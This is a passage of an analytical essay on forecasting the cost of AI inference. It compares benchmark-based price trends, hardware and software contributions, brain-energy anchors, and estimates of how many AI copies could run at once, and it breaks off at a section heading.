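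The price per token is also misleading. Models use very different numbers of tokens to do the same job, so the price per token can rise while the cost of the job falls. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens to reach a score of roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed only about 5 million. The total cost fell about threefold while the number of tokens fell almost ninefold, so the price per token must have roughly tripled.

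A better method has four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score on it.
2. For each model, multiply the tokens it used on the benchmark by their price.
3. At each date, find the cheapest model that reaches the score.
4. Fit a trend to those lowest costs.

### Epoch AI's price of thought

The largest recent estimate comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report behind the 13-fold figure. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and uses the lowest cost of reaching each score across models, reasoning settings and token limits. Since 2023, the cost of a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter. After four quarters, 8% of the original cost remains, which is a 13-fold annual fall.

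The pace of decline varies by subject. In their summary, Roodman and Bye put it at 50% to 52% a quarter for mathematics (16-fold to 19-fold a year) and 39% to 43% a quarter for games (7-fold to 10-fold a year). The decline isn't always smooth. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026.

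The report's best-known example is from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. OpenAI's o3, which Roodman and Bye date to January 2025, could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. The cost fell at least 80-fold a year, much faster than the report's average, so this example is a poor basis for a forecast. A single pricing decision can also change such a comparison a great deal. OpenAI has cut Luna's price fivefold, or by 80%, since its launch.

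The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first achieves it. The initial drop is 66% a quarter, equivalent to 75-fold a year, but two years later it is only 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, which competitors and better technology then remove. If the slowdown is steady, the price falls roughly 300-fold in the first two years. Forecasters should therefore expect the cost of human-level work to fall steeply soon after a model first manages it, and much more slowly afterwards.

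### Separating software from chips and competition

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, first released in November 2025, tried to measure how much of the fall comes from software. They combined token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs with the lowest prices on archived copies of a price-comparison site, covering April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

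**log(cost) = a + b × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × time**

The middle term accounts for differences in score. It uses a transformed score because going from 90% to 95% is harder than going from 50% to 55%. The last term gives the change in cost over time for models with the same score. The main results leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a buyer would have no reason to choose it.

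Their headline finding is that the price of a given score falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They isolated the contribution of software in two steps. First, they repeated the analysis using only open-weight models, which anyone can download and offer as a service. Hosts of the same model compete on price, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. Second, they divided the result by the fall in hardware prices, which they put at 30% a year. What remains is about threefold a year:

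| Benchmark | Annual fall, all models | Open-weight models only | After removing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) |
| AIME-style mathematics | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3-fold (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | too few models | too few models |

The brackets show 90% confidence intervals. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for about 70% of the fall on GPQA Diamond and about half on the mathematics test, where competition seems to have contributed much more. Using the newer figure of 49% annual improvement in chips would lower the software figures only slightly, to about 3.1-fold.

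An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, posted on the forum LessWrong, removed the effect of hardware in a different way, by comparing what hosts were charging in mid-2025 for open models of different ages. All the models were running on current chips by then, so differences in price had to come from something else. The estimated fall in price ranged from threefold or fourfold a year to about twelvefold, depending on the statistical method.

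The threefold annual fall in price is for the best open models available at each price. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the fall on GPQA Diamond was only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware alone should have produced. They think this is because many developers have other aims, such as faster answers. Buyers can ignore those models, so the sample of best models is the better guide to how cheap a given level of performance can be. Still, selecting the best models in hindsight makes progress look more orderly than it was.

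A threefold improvement in software and a 1.5-fold improvement in chips multiply to 4.5-fold a year. This is close to the 4.7-fold rate that Roodman and Bye found two years after a score is first reached. The studies used different benchmarks and periods, so the match could be a coincidence, but it fits their explanation that prices fall faster at first partly because an initial premium disappears. A forecaster who attributed the whole 13-fold fall to software would overestimate how much of it will continue.

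### Why the best models keep getting more expensive

The cost of reaching a fixed score has been falling, but the cost of running whichever model holds the record has been rising 3-fold to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. They show how both can happen with an example in which inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement in the score takes a hundred times as much inference, so a record run costs ten times as much as before. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on one run of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

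Some of the progress in benchmark scores therefore comes from spending more. For models on the price-performance frontier, GPQA Diamond scores improved about half as fast once the researchers held cost constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference on the mathematics and programming benchmarks. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, improved those skills without directly raising the cost of running the model.

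Human-level performance on a particular job is a fixed target. Once a model reaches it, the falling price of that level of performance is the relevant trend for forecasting running costs. Before then, rising frontier costs matter more, because they suggest how expensive the first model to reach the target might be.

### Why other price studies find slower falls

In 2025 Epoch AI had estimated that token prices for a given level of performance were falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues got lower numbers partly because they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, and partly because their data left out the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

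Other studies find much slower declines because they measure something different. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices for the cheapest class of models halve about every 1.1 years, while prices for flagship models show almost no steady fall. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) cites figures from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the average price American businesses paid for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. Ramp's economist attributes this both to price cuts and to customers switching to simpler models, so part of the saving came from buying a different product.

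| Source | What it follows | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13-fold a year |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed score, 2024 to 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold a year |
| Du | Token price of the cheapest class of models | 1.9-fold a year |
| Zhu | Token prices of all models, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold a year |
| Roytburg | What businesses pay per token, for any model | 1.7-fold in six months |

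Zhu averages over the whole market, while Roodman looks for the cheapest option, but this explains only part of the gap between 1.7-fold and 13-fold. When Zhu followed just the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, token prices still fell only 1.6-fold or 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level. Token prices also don't reflect savings from shorter answers.

The measured rate of decline also depends on the period. Half of the fall in Zhu's main index came in two months of 2025, when cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index didn't fall from January to July 2026. The choice of models affects the rate even more. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a related index fell about 7-fold a year, or 21-fold when Zhu gave more weight to the models people used most.

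Studies that track the price of reaching a fixed score come closest to what a forecaster needs, because a buyer can choose the cheapest model that does a particular job well enough. The slower figures, however, show that most customers' bills don't fall 13-fold a year.

### Where the software savings come from

Software can lower the cost of a task by reducing the operations per token, the number of tokens or the cost of each operation.

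**Smaller models.** In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one's answers and the reasoning behind them. Developers can also train a small model on much more data than usual, or on better data. If a model with 10 billion active parameters learns to do what once took 100 billion, each token needs a tenth of the arithmetic and a tenth of the memory traffic for weights.

Sparse mixture-of-experts models can store more knowledge than dense models without doing more arithmetic for each token. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, they offer some of the best value among open models at medium and high cost, while dense models remain better value at the lowest accuracy levels. The researchers think each expert may need a minimum size to be useful. But many of the sparse models are newer, so their advantage may partly come from other improvements.

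Lowering precision, for example by using 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones, makes each operation cheaper without changing the number of operations. Price studies that adjust only for the trend in chip prices count the saving as a software gain, although it often depends on new hardware.

**Shorter reasoning.** Developers can train a model to reach an answer in fewer steps. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Models have also become better at solving problems in a single step, without writing out any reasoning first.

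**Better serving software.** In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. When the guesses are right, the chip fetches the large model's weights once for several tokens instead of once for each. Paged attention divides the memory for each conversation into small blocks and assigns them only as needed, which leaves room for more users in a batch. Other methods compress the stored conversation or have the model read only part of it.

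These savings multiply, so halving the active parameters, the tokens and the cost per operation cuts the cost of a task to an eighth. But some savings can offset others, because a smaller model may need more reasoning tokens to get the same answer.

### Whether lower prices mean lower costs

In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss. Some of the fall in prices might therefore come from a growing subsidy, which would disappear when the companies had to make a profit.

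A subsidy affects the trend only if it grows, and it would have to grow enormously to explain this one. A 13-fold annual fall compounds to about 2,200-fold over three years. If sellers covered all their costs at the start and only half at the end, the subsidy would account for a factor of two. Open-weight models provide better evidence, because many of their hosts didn't train them and have less reason to sell them at a loss. Their prices have still fallen more than fourfold a year for a given score. Erdil estimates that the markup on hosted Llama models was less than twofold in 2024, which also suggests that those prices were fairly close to costs.

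Subsidies affect the level of prices more than the trend. A forecast that starts from a price covering half the cost will be too low by a factor of two in every later year.

### Whether benchmarks flatter small models

A distilled model, meaning a small model trained to imitate a larger one, may do well on familiar kinds of test questions and worse on unusual work. Epoch AI concedes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that part of the fast price decline might be an artefact of measuring capability with benchmarks. Developers may also have trained a model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score without making it more useful.

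Zhu looked for signs of leaked questions in ten benchmarks that link older and newer models. Six of the nine that could be tested behaved differently for models released in different years. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but so could other changes over time. Leaving out those six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated price decline from about 40% a year to 29%. With another statistical method, the estimate fell from 59% to 32%.

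Leaked questions can raise models' scores without changing which model ranks higher. But a price trend also depends on how much better one model is than another, so even modest inflation of newer models' scores makes prices seem to fall faster. Zhu's result is a good reason to give the lower estimates more weight, and to prefer a test on the buyer's own work where one is available. It doesn't show that the 13-fold figure is wrong by the same proportion, since the benchmarks and methods differ.

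### What a finished task costs

Unlike a benchmark question, paid work usually isn't finished until someone has checked the answer and accepted it. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's summary argued that retries, checking software and human approval cost extra, and that the full price of a completed task is probably falling much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

Suppose a model does a task for $1 of inference, and a person paid $60 an hour spends five minutes checking it, for a total of $6. If inference becomes 13 times cheaper and nothing else changes, the total falls only to $5.08. Once human work makes up most of the cost, the price of inference matters little unless models also become reliable enough to need less checking.

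There is little direct evidence about how the price of a finished task has changed. Zhu tried to build an index of the price per completed task, but all the results were consistent with either a rise or a fall. The token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, so the index couldn't detect models becoming more efficient over time, and it covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's price frontier. Its failure to find a decline isn't evidence that there was none. Gundlach and colleagues' result for SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, is also too uncertain to rule out a small rise in cost. The evidence for falling prices is therefore stronger for exam questions than for the kind of work that companies pay people to do.

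Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said she would like business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens. If sellers adopt that pricing, researchers will be able to measure the cost of finished tasks much more directly.

### Toby Ord's case that inference costs will persist

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the cost of inference will be a lasting burden on AI progress. As Epoch AI describes his argument, developers now improve models through reinforcement learning, which works largely by teaching a model to make good use of longer outputs. Each gain in ability therefore makes inference more expensive every time the model is used.

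Ord also argued that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. He compared two charts OpenAI published with its o1 model, both showing scores on a mathematics exam. Giving the model 100 times as much computation when answering raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as far. Going from 20% to 80% through training alone would therefore take two successive 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times the computation.

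Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain agreed that harder tasks often need longer outputs, but disagreed that those tasks must stay expensive. Ord had looked at models that were the best available at release, so he missed how quickly the price of their abilities fell afterwards. Denain estimated that this price falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At those rates, a job that first costs $50,000 would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

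Denain also thought the 10,000-fold figure rested on too little data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' computation axes, and the charts had only a few points from which to judge the slopes. Better training methods can also change those slopes. In one later study, a newer method of reinforcement learning improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one, although at a much smaller scale.

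Ord and Denain largely describe different buyers. Someone who always needs the best model faces the rising costs that Ord describes, while someone with a fixed job can wait for the price to fall. The disagreement matters most for long, difficult work. If a job inherently takes thousands of steps, a model can shorten each step but can't skip them all. Denain also expects that models below some minimum size will lack general ability, however well developers train them. Both limits suggest that the price of a fixed job will eventually fall more slowly, even if Denain is right about the next few years.

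### How much room software has left

Forethought estimates that better software could increase effective computation by about 12 orders of magnitude, meaning that the same chips would achieve as much as a trillion times as many chips running today's software. The estimate comes from comparing how efficiently people and AI models learn:

1. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. This is what a brain doing 10^15 FLOP/s would do in about 30 years.
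2. Forethought, writing in March 2025, assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP. If each operation were as useful as one in a brain, GPT-6 would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which leaves five orders of magnitude.
3. Brains aren't the limit either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is poor material, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Davidson and Houlden (2025) put the further room at 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.
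4. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with 12 in the middle.

Forethought calls this a rough estimate, and each step is uncertain. The range of estimates for the brain's computation alone could move the first figure by two orders of magnitude in either direction. The last step contributes more than half of the total and depends mostly on judgement.

The larger problem for a forecast of running costs is that the estimate is about training, and the same comparison gives a very different answer for inference. At 50 tokens a second, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs a hundredth of the computation in the central estimate for the brain. So although models learn far less efficiently than people, they don't obviously use more computation while working.

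Better training makes models cheaper to run if it allows them to be smaller. Training computation grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, while the computation for each token grows only with the number of active parameters. If a better method reduced parameters and data equally, a 100-fold saving in training would give a 10-fold saving in inference, and a saving of twelve orders of magnitude in training would give six in inference. If the method reduced only the amount of data, inference would take as much computation as before, and much of Forethought's case depends on learning more from better data.

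Even a reduction of six orders of magnitude looks implausible if it all has to come from smaller models. That would mean shrinking 100 billion active parameters to 100,000, which take up 200 kilobytes at 16 bits each, less than the text of a typical novel. A sparse model could store knowledge in weights it rarely uses, or look things up, but nobody has shown that so few active parameters can do skilled work.

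The known sources of waste give a rough estimate of how much software could still improve inference. The large chat service that Oviedo and colleagues modelled achieves 6% to 16% of its chips' rated efficiency, so perfect serving software could improve efficiency by a factor of 6 to 16. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic could add another factor of two. If developers could also cut both active parameters and tokens per task tenfold, the total improvement would be roughly 1,000-fold to 3,000-fold, or a little over three orders of magnitude. The two tenfold reductions are guesses, and a new kind of model could go further. But three orders of magnitude is a more defensible central figure for inference than twelve, and at a threefold improvement each year, software would exhaust these gains in six or seven years.

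## Combining the anchors into a forecast

A forecaster can combine the brain's power use, the price of electricity and the price trends in one calculation. The illustrative version here starts by assuming that an hour of agent work costs $10.

An hour here means the amount of work that would take a skilled person an hour. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) estimates these hourly costs from a chart by METR, a group that tests AI agents. The estimates for software tasks range from $0.40 for two models at their most economical to $350 for OpenAI's o3 on the longest tasks it could manage, compared with $120 for a human engineer. The midpoint of the AI range on a logarithmic scale is about $12, so $10 is a reasonable place to start.

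Ord's high figures are doubtful because METR had estimated the cost of OpenAI's newer models from the prices of an older one, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. The figures are also for tasks on which the agent fails half the time, so an hour of successful work costs roughly twice as much. An hour of work here means work that would take a person an hour. Agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they can do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so an agent that runs for an hour may do several hours' work and cost several times $10.

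A 20-watt brain uses 0.02 kilowatt-hours in an hour, which costs $0.002 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The agent costs 5,000 times as much, a gap of 3.7 orders of magnitude. At the 8.34 cents in Epoch AI's data-centre model, the gap is 3.8. The time needed to close it depends on which trend continues:

| Trend | Fall in cost per year | Years to fall 5,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of a fixed benchmark score | 13-fold | 3.3 |
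| The same price two years after a model first reaches the score | 4.7-fold | 5.5 |
| Chip price-performance alone | 1.49-fold | 21 |

The first two rates come from Roodman and Bye, and the third comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If models have only just learned to do the job, its price should fall very fast at first and then slow to the second rate, which closes the gap in just under four years.

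The price of electricity hardly changes the forecast. American commercial customers paid 14.37 cents per kilowatt-hour in February 2026, according to EUCI, a training company for the power industry. Using that price instead of ten cents shortens the 5.5 years by about three months.

### What it would take to match the brain's electricity bill

The agent's $10 covers chips, buildings and staff as well as electricity, while the brain's $0.002 covers only energy. If electricity is 7% of the agent's cost, as in Epoch AI's model, an hour of work takes about 7 kilowatt-hours, or 350 times what a brain uses. The remaining factor of 14 in the cost gap comes from including the agent's other costs.

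For the total price of an hour's work to fall to $0.002, the agent would have to use less energy than the brain, because the $0.002 would also have to cover chips. If electricity were still 7% of the total, it would have to do that work on 1.4 watt-hours, a fourteenth of the brain's energy use.

It would also have very little computation. An H100 does about 3.5 × 10^18 operations per dollar at full speed. After 5.5 years of 49% annual improvement, $0.002 would buy about 6 × 10^16 operations, or 1.7 × 10^13 per second for an hour. That is a sixtieth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, or perhaps a twentieth if the calculation starts from a 2026 chip.

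So within about six years, either prices will stop falling this fast or developers will find software that does the work more efficiently than a brain.

The second outcome is possible. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, point out that a call-centre worker's brain keeps its visual cortex and sense of smell running throughout a phone call, while an AI system could leave such parts out. A computer can also do arithmetic with a few thousand transistors, while a person uses billions of neurons. But they warn that evolution spent a very long time making brains efficient, and that engineers still have trouble matching muscles or photosynthesis. The first AI systems to do a job may be very wasteful.

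Known room for improvement in software is enough to bring the cost of running AI down to the brain's electricity bill, but not far below it. In the 5.5-year case, better chips would cut costs ninefold, leaving about 560-fold to come from software and thinner margins. The rough estimate was that software could still cut inference costs 1,000-fold to 3,000-fold. Extending the 4.7-fold trend to ten years would require almost 100,000-fold from software and margins. A forecaster who extends the trend that far needs to explain where the extra savings would come from.

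### Testing the brain anchor on an exam question

The science test GPQA Diamond allows a direct comparison between AI and people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scores 75% on it at $0.0004 a question. The test's creators had skilled people from other fields attempt the questions with full access to the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), they spent more than 30 minutes on average and got 34% right, when guessing would get 25%.

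A brain uses 10 watt-hours in half an hour of thinking, which would cost $0.001 as electricity. Luna's full price per question is less than half of that. If the price covers OpenAI's costs and electricity is 7% of it, Luna uses about 0.3 watt-hours per question, roughly 1/35 of the brain's energy. In January 2025, the same score cost 30 cents a question, or 300 times the cost of the brain's electricity. The price fell below the brain's electricity cost in under 18 months, so that cost is not a lower limit on the price of AI for a narrow task.

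The comparison is less favourable to Luna if the person is an expert. People with or working towards a doctorate in the right field scored 65% on the full set of questions, and some of them may have answered quickly from memory. Luna's price would pay for 12 minutes of brain time at $0.002 an hour, so an expert who answered faster than that would still be cheaper by this measure. The scores also aren't quite comparable, because the human figures cover all 448 questions, while Diamond is a subset of 198 that includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts missed.

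Success on one narrow task also doesn't show that a whole job will be as cheap. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, an independent researcher, gives the example of arithmetic. Computers replaced human calculators long ago and now do their work for almost nothing, because brains are badly suited to multiplying numbers, but this didn't make other work cheap. Multiple-choice science questions may be similar, since a model can recall facts that a non-expert has to look up.

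Most jobs also take many more steps than an exam question. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a METR test in which six models tried to speed up a program that people had already heavily optimised. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that people would need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain. The agents could spend up to $10,000 per run, but they were better value than people only up to a spending level between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. On work like this, an agent has no single hourly cost, because each further improvement costs more than the last.

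### Replacing single numbers with ranges

The $10 forecast uses a single value for each input, which hides how uncertain the answer is. A better version gives each input a range that the forecaster is 90% sure contains the true value. A computer can then draw a random value from each range, calculate the cost, and repeat this thousands of times to get a range of costs.

A forecaster can also combine the ranges by hand if the inputs are independent and each range is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The forecaster measures the distance from the middle of each range to its end in orders of magnitude, squares these distances, adds them and takes the square root to get the same distance for the forecast. Multiplying all the lowest values together, and then all the highest, gives too wide a range, because the inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction.

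The table applies this in two ways to the cost of an hour of work five years from now. The trend method starts from today's price, while the brain method starts from the computation a brain does and prices it on H100s at about a dollar an hour. The ranges for today's cost, the annual fall and utilisation are judgements.

| Method | Input | Range | Effect on the answer, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
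| Trend | Cost of an hour today | $1 to $100 | 10-fold |
| Trend | Annual fall in cost | 2-fold to 13-fold | 108-fold |
| Brain | FLOP/s needed | 10^13 to 10^17 | 100-fold |
| Brain | Utilisation | 3% to 30% | about 3-fold |
| Brain | Annual gain in chip price-performance | 36% to 66% | about 1.6-fold |

The trend method gives a central cost of $0.003 an hour, with a range from $0.00002 to $0.50. The annual fall in cost accounts for about 80% of the uncertainty, measured by its share of the squared distances. Its effect is smaller over shorter periods, and for forecasts less than about two and a half years ahead, today's cost of the work matters more.

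The brain method gives $1.40 an hour, with a range from one cent to about $170. The estimate of the brain's computation accounts for over 90% of the uncertainty, so better data on chip prices would hardly narrow the range.

Agreement among published forecasts doesn't make the brain estimate more certain, because many of them use the same source. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), for instance, explains why brains are hard to describe in FLOP/s and then adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. If that figure is wrong, every forecast that uses it is wrong in the same direction.

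The central estimates differ almost 500-fold because the trend method assumes software and margins will keep improving about 3.4-fold a year, while the brain method assumes the work will always take as much computation as a brain uses. Random sampling cannot show which assumption is right.

For a job that agents already do, the trend method is better, and the high brain estimates don't matter. A buyer who pays $10 for the job today can keep using the same model as chips improve. At the current rate of improvement, the cost would fall to about $1.40 in five years, even if software never improved. If no model can do the job yet, the trend method has no starting price, and the brain estimate may be the only guide.

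Prices for real work will probably fall more slowly than prices for exam questions, so a reasonable forecast is that a job costing $10 an hour today will cost one or two cents an hour in five years, with a likely range from a twentieth of a cent to a dollar. This is a judgement, and it covers only inference, not the cost of people checking the work.

A computer simulation is worth the effort when the inputs are correlated. A job that costs $100 an hour today is probably one that models have only just become able to do, and the prices of such jobs tend to fall fastest. Treating the starting cost and the annual fall as independent therefore makes the forecast range too wide.

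### Common errors

Most mistakes in these forecasts come from joining two correct numbers that don't belong together.

| Error | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing precisions | Comparing an H100 at 16 bits with Rubin at 4 bits gives an efficiency gain of 11 to 14 times. At 16 bits for both, the gain is 1.2 to 1.6 times. | One new chip seems to deliver many years of progress |
| Using peak speed for achieved speed | Pricing a busy chat service by its operations at an H100's full speed gives a cost 11 times too low | The method can't reproduce today's prices |
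| Counting hardware gains twice | The 13-fold annual fall already includes better chips. Multiplying it by 1.49 gives 19-fold. | Run backwards, the forecast gives past prices higher than buyers paid |
| Reading an energy limit as a price limit | Quoting $0.002 an hour as the price of an AI that runs on 20 watts | The total includes nothing for chips or buildings |
| Treating a benchmark score as human-level work | Turning $0.0004 for a half-hour question into $0.0008 for an hour of expert work | The result is 500 times below the lowest hourly cost Ord found |

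The first two errors often occur together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that an H100 can do about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s at best, with low precision, skipped calculations and every circuit busy, but that even 10^15 is an optimistic average for useful work. A forecaster who used the higher figure would make computation look four times cheaper.

Counting hardware gains twice causes a larger error in longer forecasts. The extra factor of 1.49 each year makes the predicted cost seven times too low after five years and more than fifty times too low after ten. To avoid this, a forecaster can use the measured price trend alone or, like Gundlach and colleagues, divide the hardware gain out of that trend before adding a separate forecast for chips.

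Testing the method on today's models before using it on future ones takes little work and catches several of these errors. If it can't predict what a current model costs to run, it is unlikely to do better for 2035.

### Checking published forecasts

Few published forecasts of long-run inference costs are detailed enough to check. The most detailed is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's entry in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They estimated a 16% chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent labour, assuming developers had already found suitable algorithms.

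They put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, about five orders of magnitude above Carlsmith's central figure. They attributed three of those orders to the complexity of single neurons, citing Beniaguev's study. The other two came from counting every moment at which a neuron could fire, about 100 a second, while they took Carlsmith to assume roughly one signal a second. By this estimate, with H100s at $2.50 an hour, running a human-level AI in 2023 would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.

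They then multiplied the two ranges of estimates by hand. For the computation needed, they gave a 10% chance to each of ten steps, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less to 10^25 or more. For chips, they gave a 50% chance that computation would become about 10 times cheaper, a 40% chance that it would become about 100 times cheaper, and small chances to other outcomes. Of the fifty resulting combinations, those that cost less than $25 an hour have a total probability of about 16%.

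The forecast depends mostly on how much computation human-level work takes, as in the brain method above. If chips were certain to become 1,000 times cheaper, the grid would give only 30%. If the chip odds stayed the same but the odds for the computation needed were spread evenly over Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17, it would give at least 85%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of the brain's computation looks too high as a guide to what AI needs. It relies heavily on a neuron study that deserves little weight in a cost forecast, and by 2025 agents were doing some software work for between $0.40 and $350 an hour. Those agents fall far short of doing nearly all valuable work, so they don't refute the 16%, but they show that some skilled work takes far less computation than the brain estimate implies. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for this, and were nearly certain that if human-level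 AI became cheap by 2043, it would be because it needed much less computation than a brain.

Their chip forecast may also be too low. They expected computation per dollar to improve about 38-fold in 15 years, or 27% a year. Epoch AI has measured an improvement of 49% a year since 2023. Over 15 years, that rate would give a gain of about 400-fold, though three years is a short record for such a long projection.

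Shulman's forecast starts from the brain. 80,000 Hours summarises it as a world in which one cent of electricity does work that would cost hundreds of dollars today. The arithmetic is right, since one cent buys 0.1 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt brain for five hours, and five hours of a professional's time at $100 an hour costs $500. But this figure covers only the cost of energy once computers match the brain's efficiency, and it doesn't include a date for when they will.

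In the same interview, Shulman compared wages with the price of chips. An H100 costs about $30,000, which a worker paid $100 an hour earns in 300 hours. He thinks its computing power is close to the brain's, although it has less memory. Owning and powering the chip costs about a dollar an hour, 500 times the cost of the electricity needed to supply a brain's power. That would still be extremely cheap labour if the software existed, but a forecast of prices should start from a dollar an hour. Shulman also expects chips to cost more if manufacturers expand very quickly, because they would have to recover the cost of their factories in less time.

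Sam Altman predicts in *The Gentle Singularity* that as data-centre production becomes automated, the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity. Electricity is 5% to 11% of the cost of inference today, so removing every other cost would make inference 9 to 20 times cheaper. An hour of agent work would then cost between $0.50 and $1.10 instead of $10. Reaching the brain's $0.002 an hour would still require cutting the energy used per hour of work by a factor of 250 to 550, which cheaper construction can't do.

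Prices may also stay well above the cost of electricity while computation is scarce. If buyers want more AI work than the world's chips can supply, they will bid up the price of running a model, however little energy it uses. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy where AI can do all valuable work. Wages in the model converge to the opportunity cost of the computation needed to reproduce a person's work, which is what that computation could earn in its best other use.

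## Counting how many AI copies could run

How scarce AI work will be depends on how many copies of a model can run at once. A copy here is one continuously running session of a model doing work. Forecasters count copies in two ways:

**copies = number of chips × copies per chip**

**copies = available power ÷ power per copy**

The first approach is better for the next few years, because chipmakers' output is fairly predictable that far ahead. The second is better for the long run, because it doesn't require a forecast of chip production.

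### Epoch AI's count for 2027

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarise the most detailed recent count, which Li made in three steps:

1. Li projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027. This memory is in short supply, so it limits how many AI chips anyone can make.
2. He worked out how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 that memory could supply.
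3. He multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents one GB300 can run at once, which depends on the model.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that 30 to 170 million copies of the most capable models could run. For Claude Fable 5, one of the most demanding of these, the estimate is 30 to 60 million. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

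In AgentPerf, a benchmark of agent work that also uses DeepSeek V4 Pro, one GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. If Li used a similar figure, 1.9 billion copies would need about 33 million GB300s, and each chip could run only one to five copies of a top model. In 8-bit arithmetic, these chips would equal about 83 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's total in May 2026 at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s.

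The choice of model changes the count about 60-fold, far more than any likely error in the number of chips would. The type of chip also changes the count. Nvidia's older H200 ran 1.4 agents in the same benchmark and the GB300 ran 41 times as many, although the H200 does about 40% as much arithmetic as the GB300.

Li's figures assume that every chip is installed, powered and running agents. Li and Bye warn that slow data-centre construction could delay the use of some chips.

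### From copies to full-time workers

A copy that never stops works 168 hours a week, about 4.2 times as many as a full-time employee who works 40. Li's 30 to 170 million copies would therefore work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees, and 1.9 billion copies as many as 8 billion. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

Hours are a poor measure of output, though. A fuller conversion would be:

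**equivalent workers = copies × 4.2 × speed compared with a person × share of work good enough to use**

If an agent works three times as fast as a person but half of its work is unusable, each copy does the work of about six people. If it is no faster and 90% of its work is unusable, each copy does less than half the work of one person. Both factors vary widely between tasks, so an employer would learn little of what they want to know from a single total for the whole economy.

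### Counts based on a training cluster

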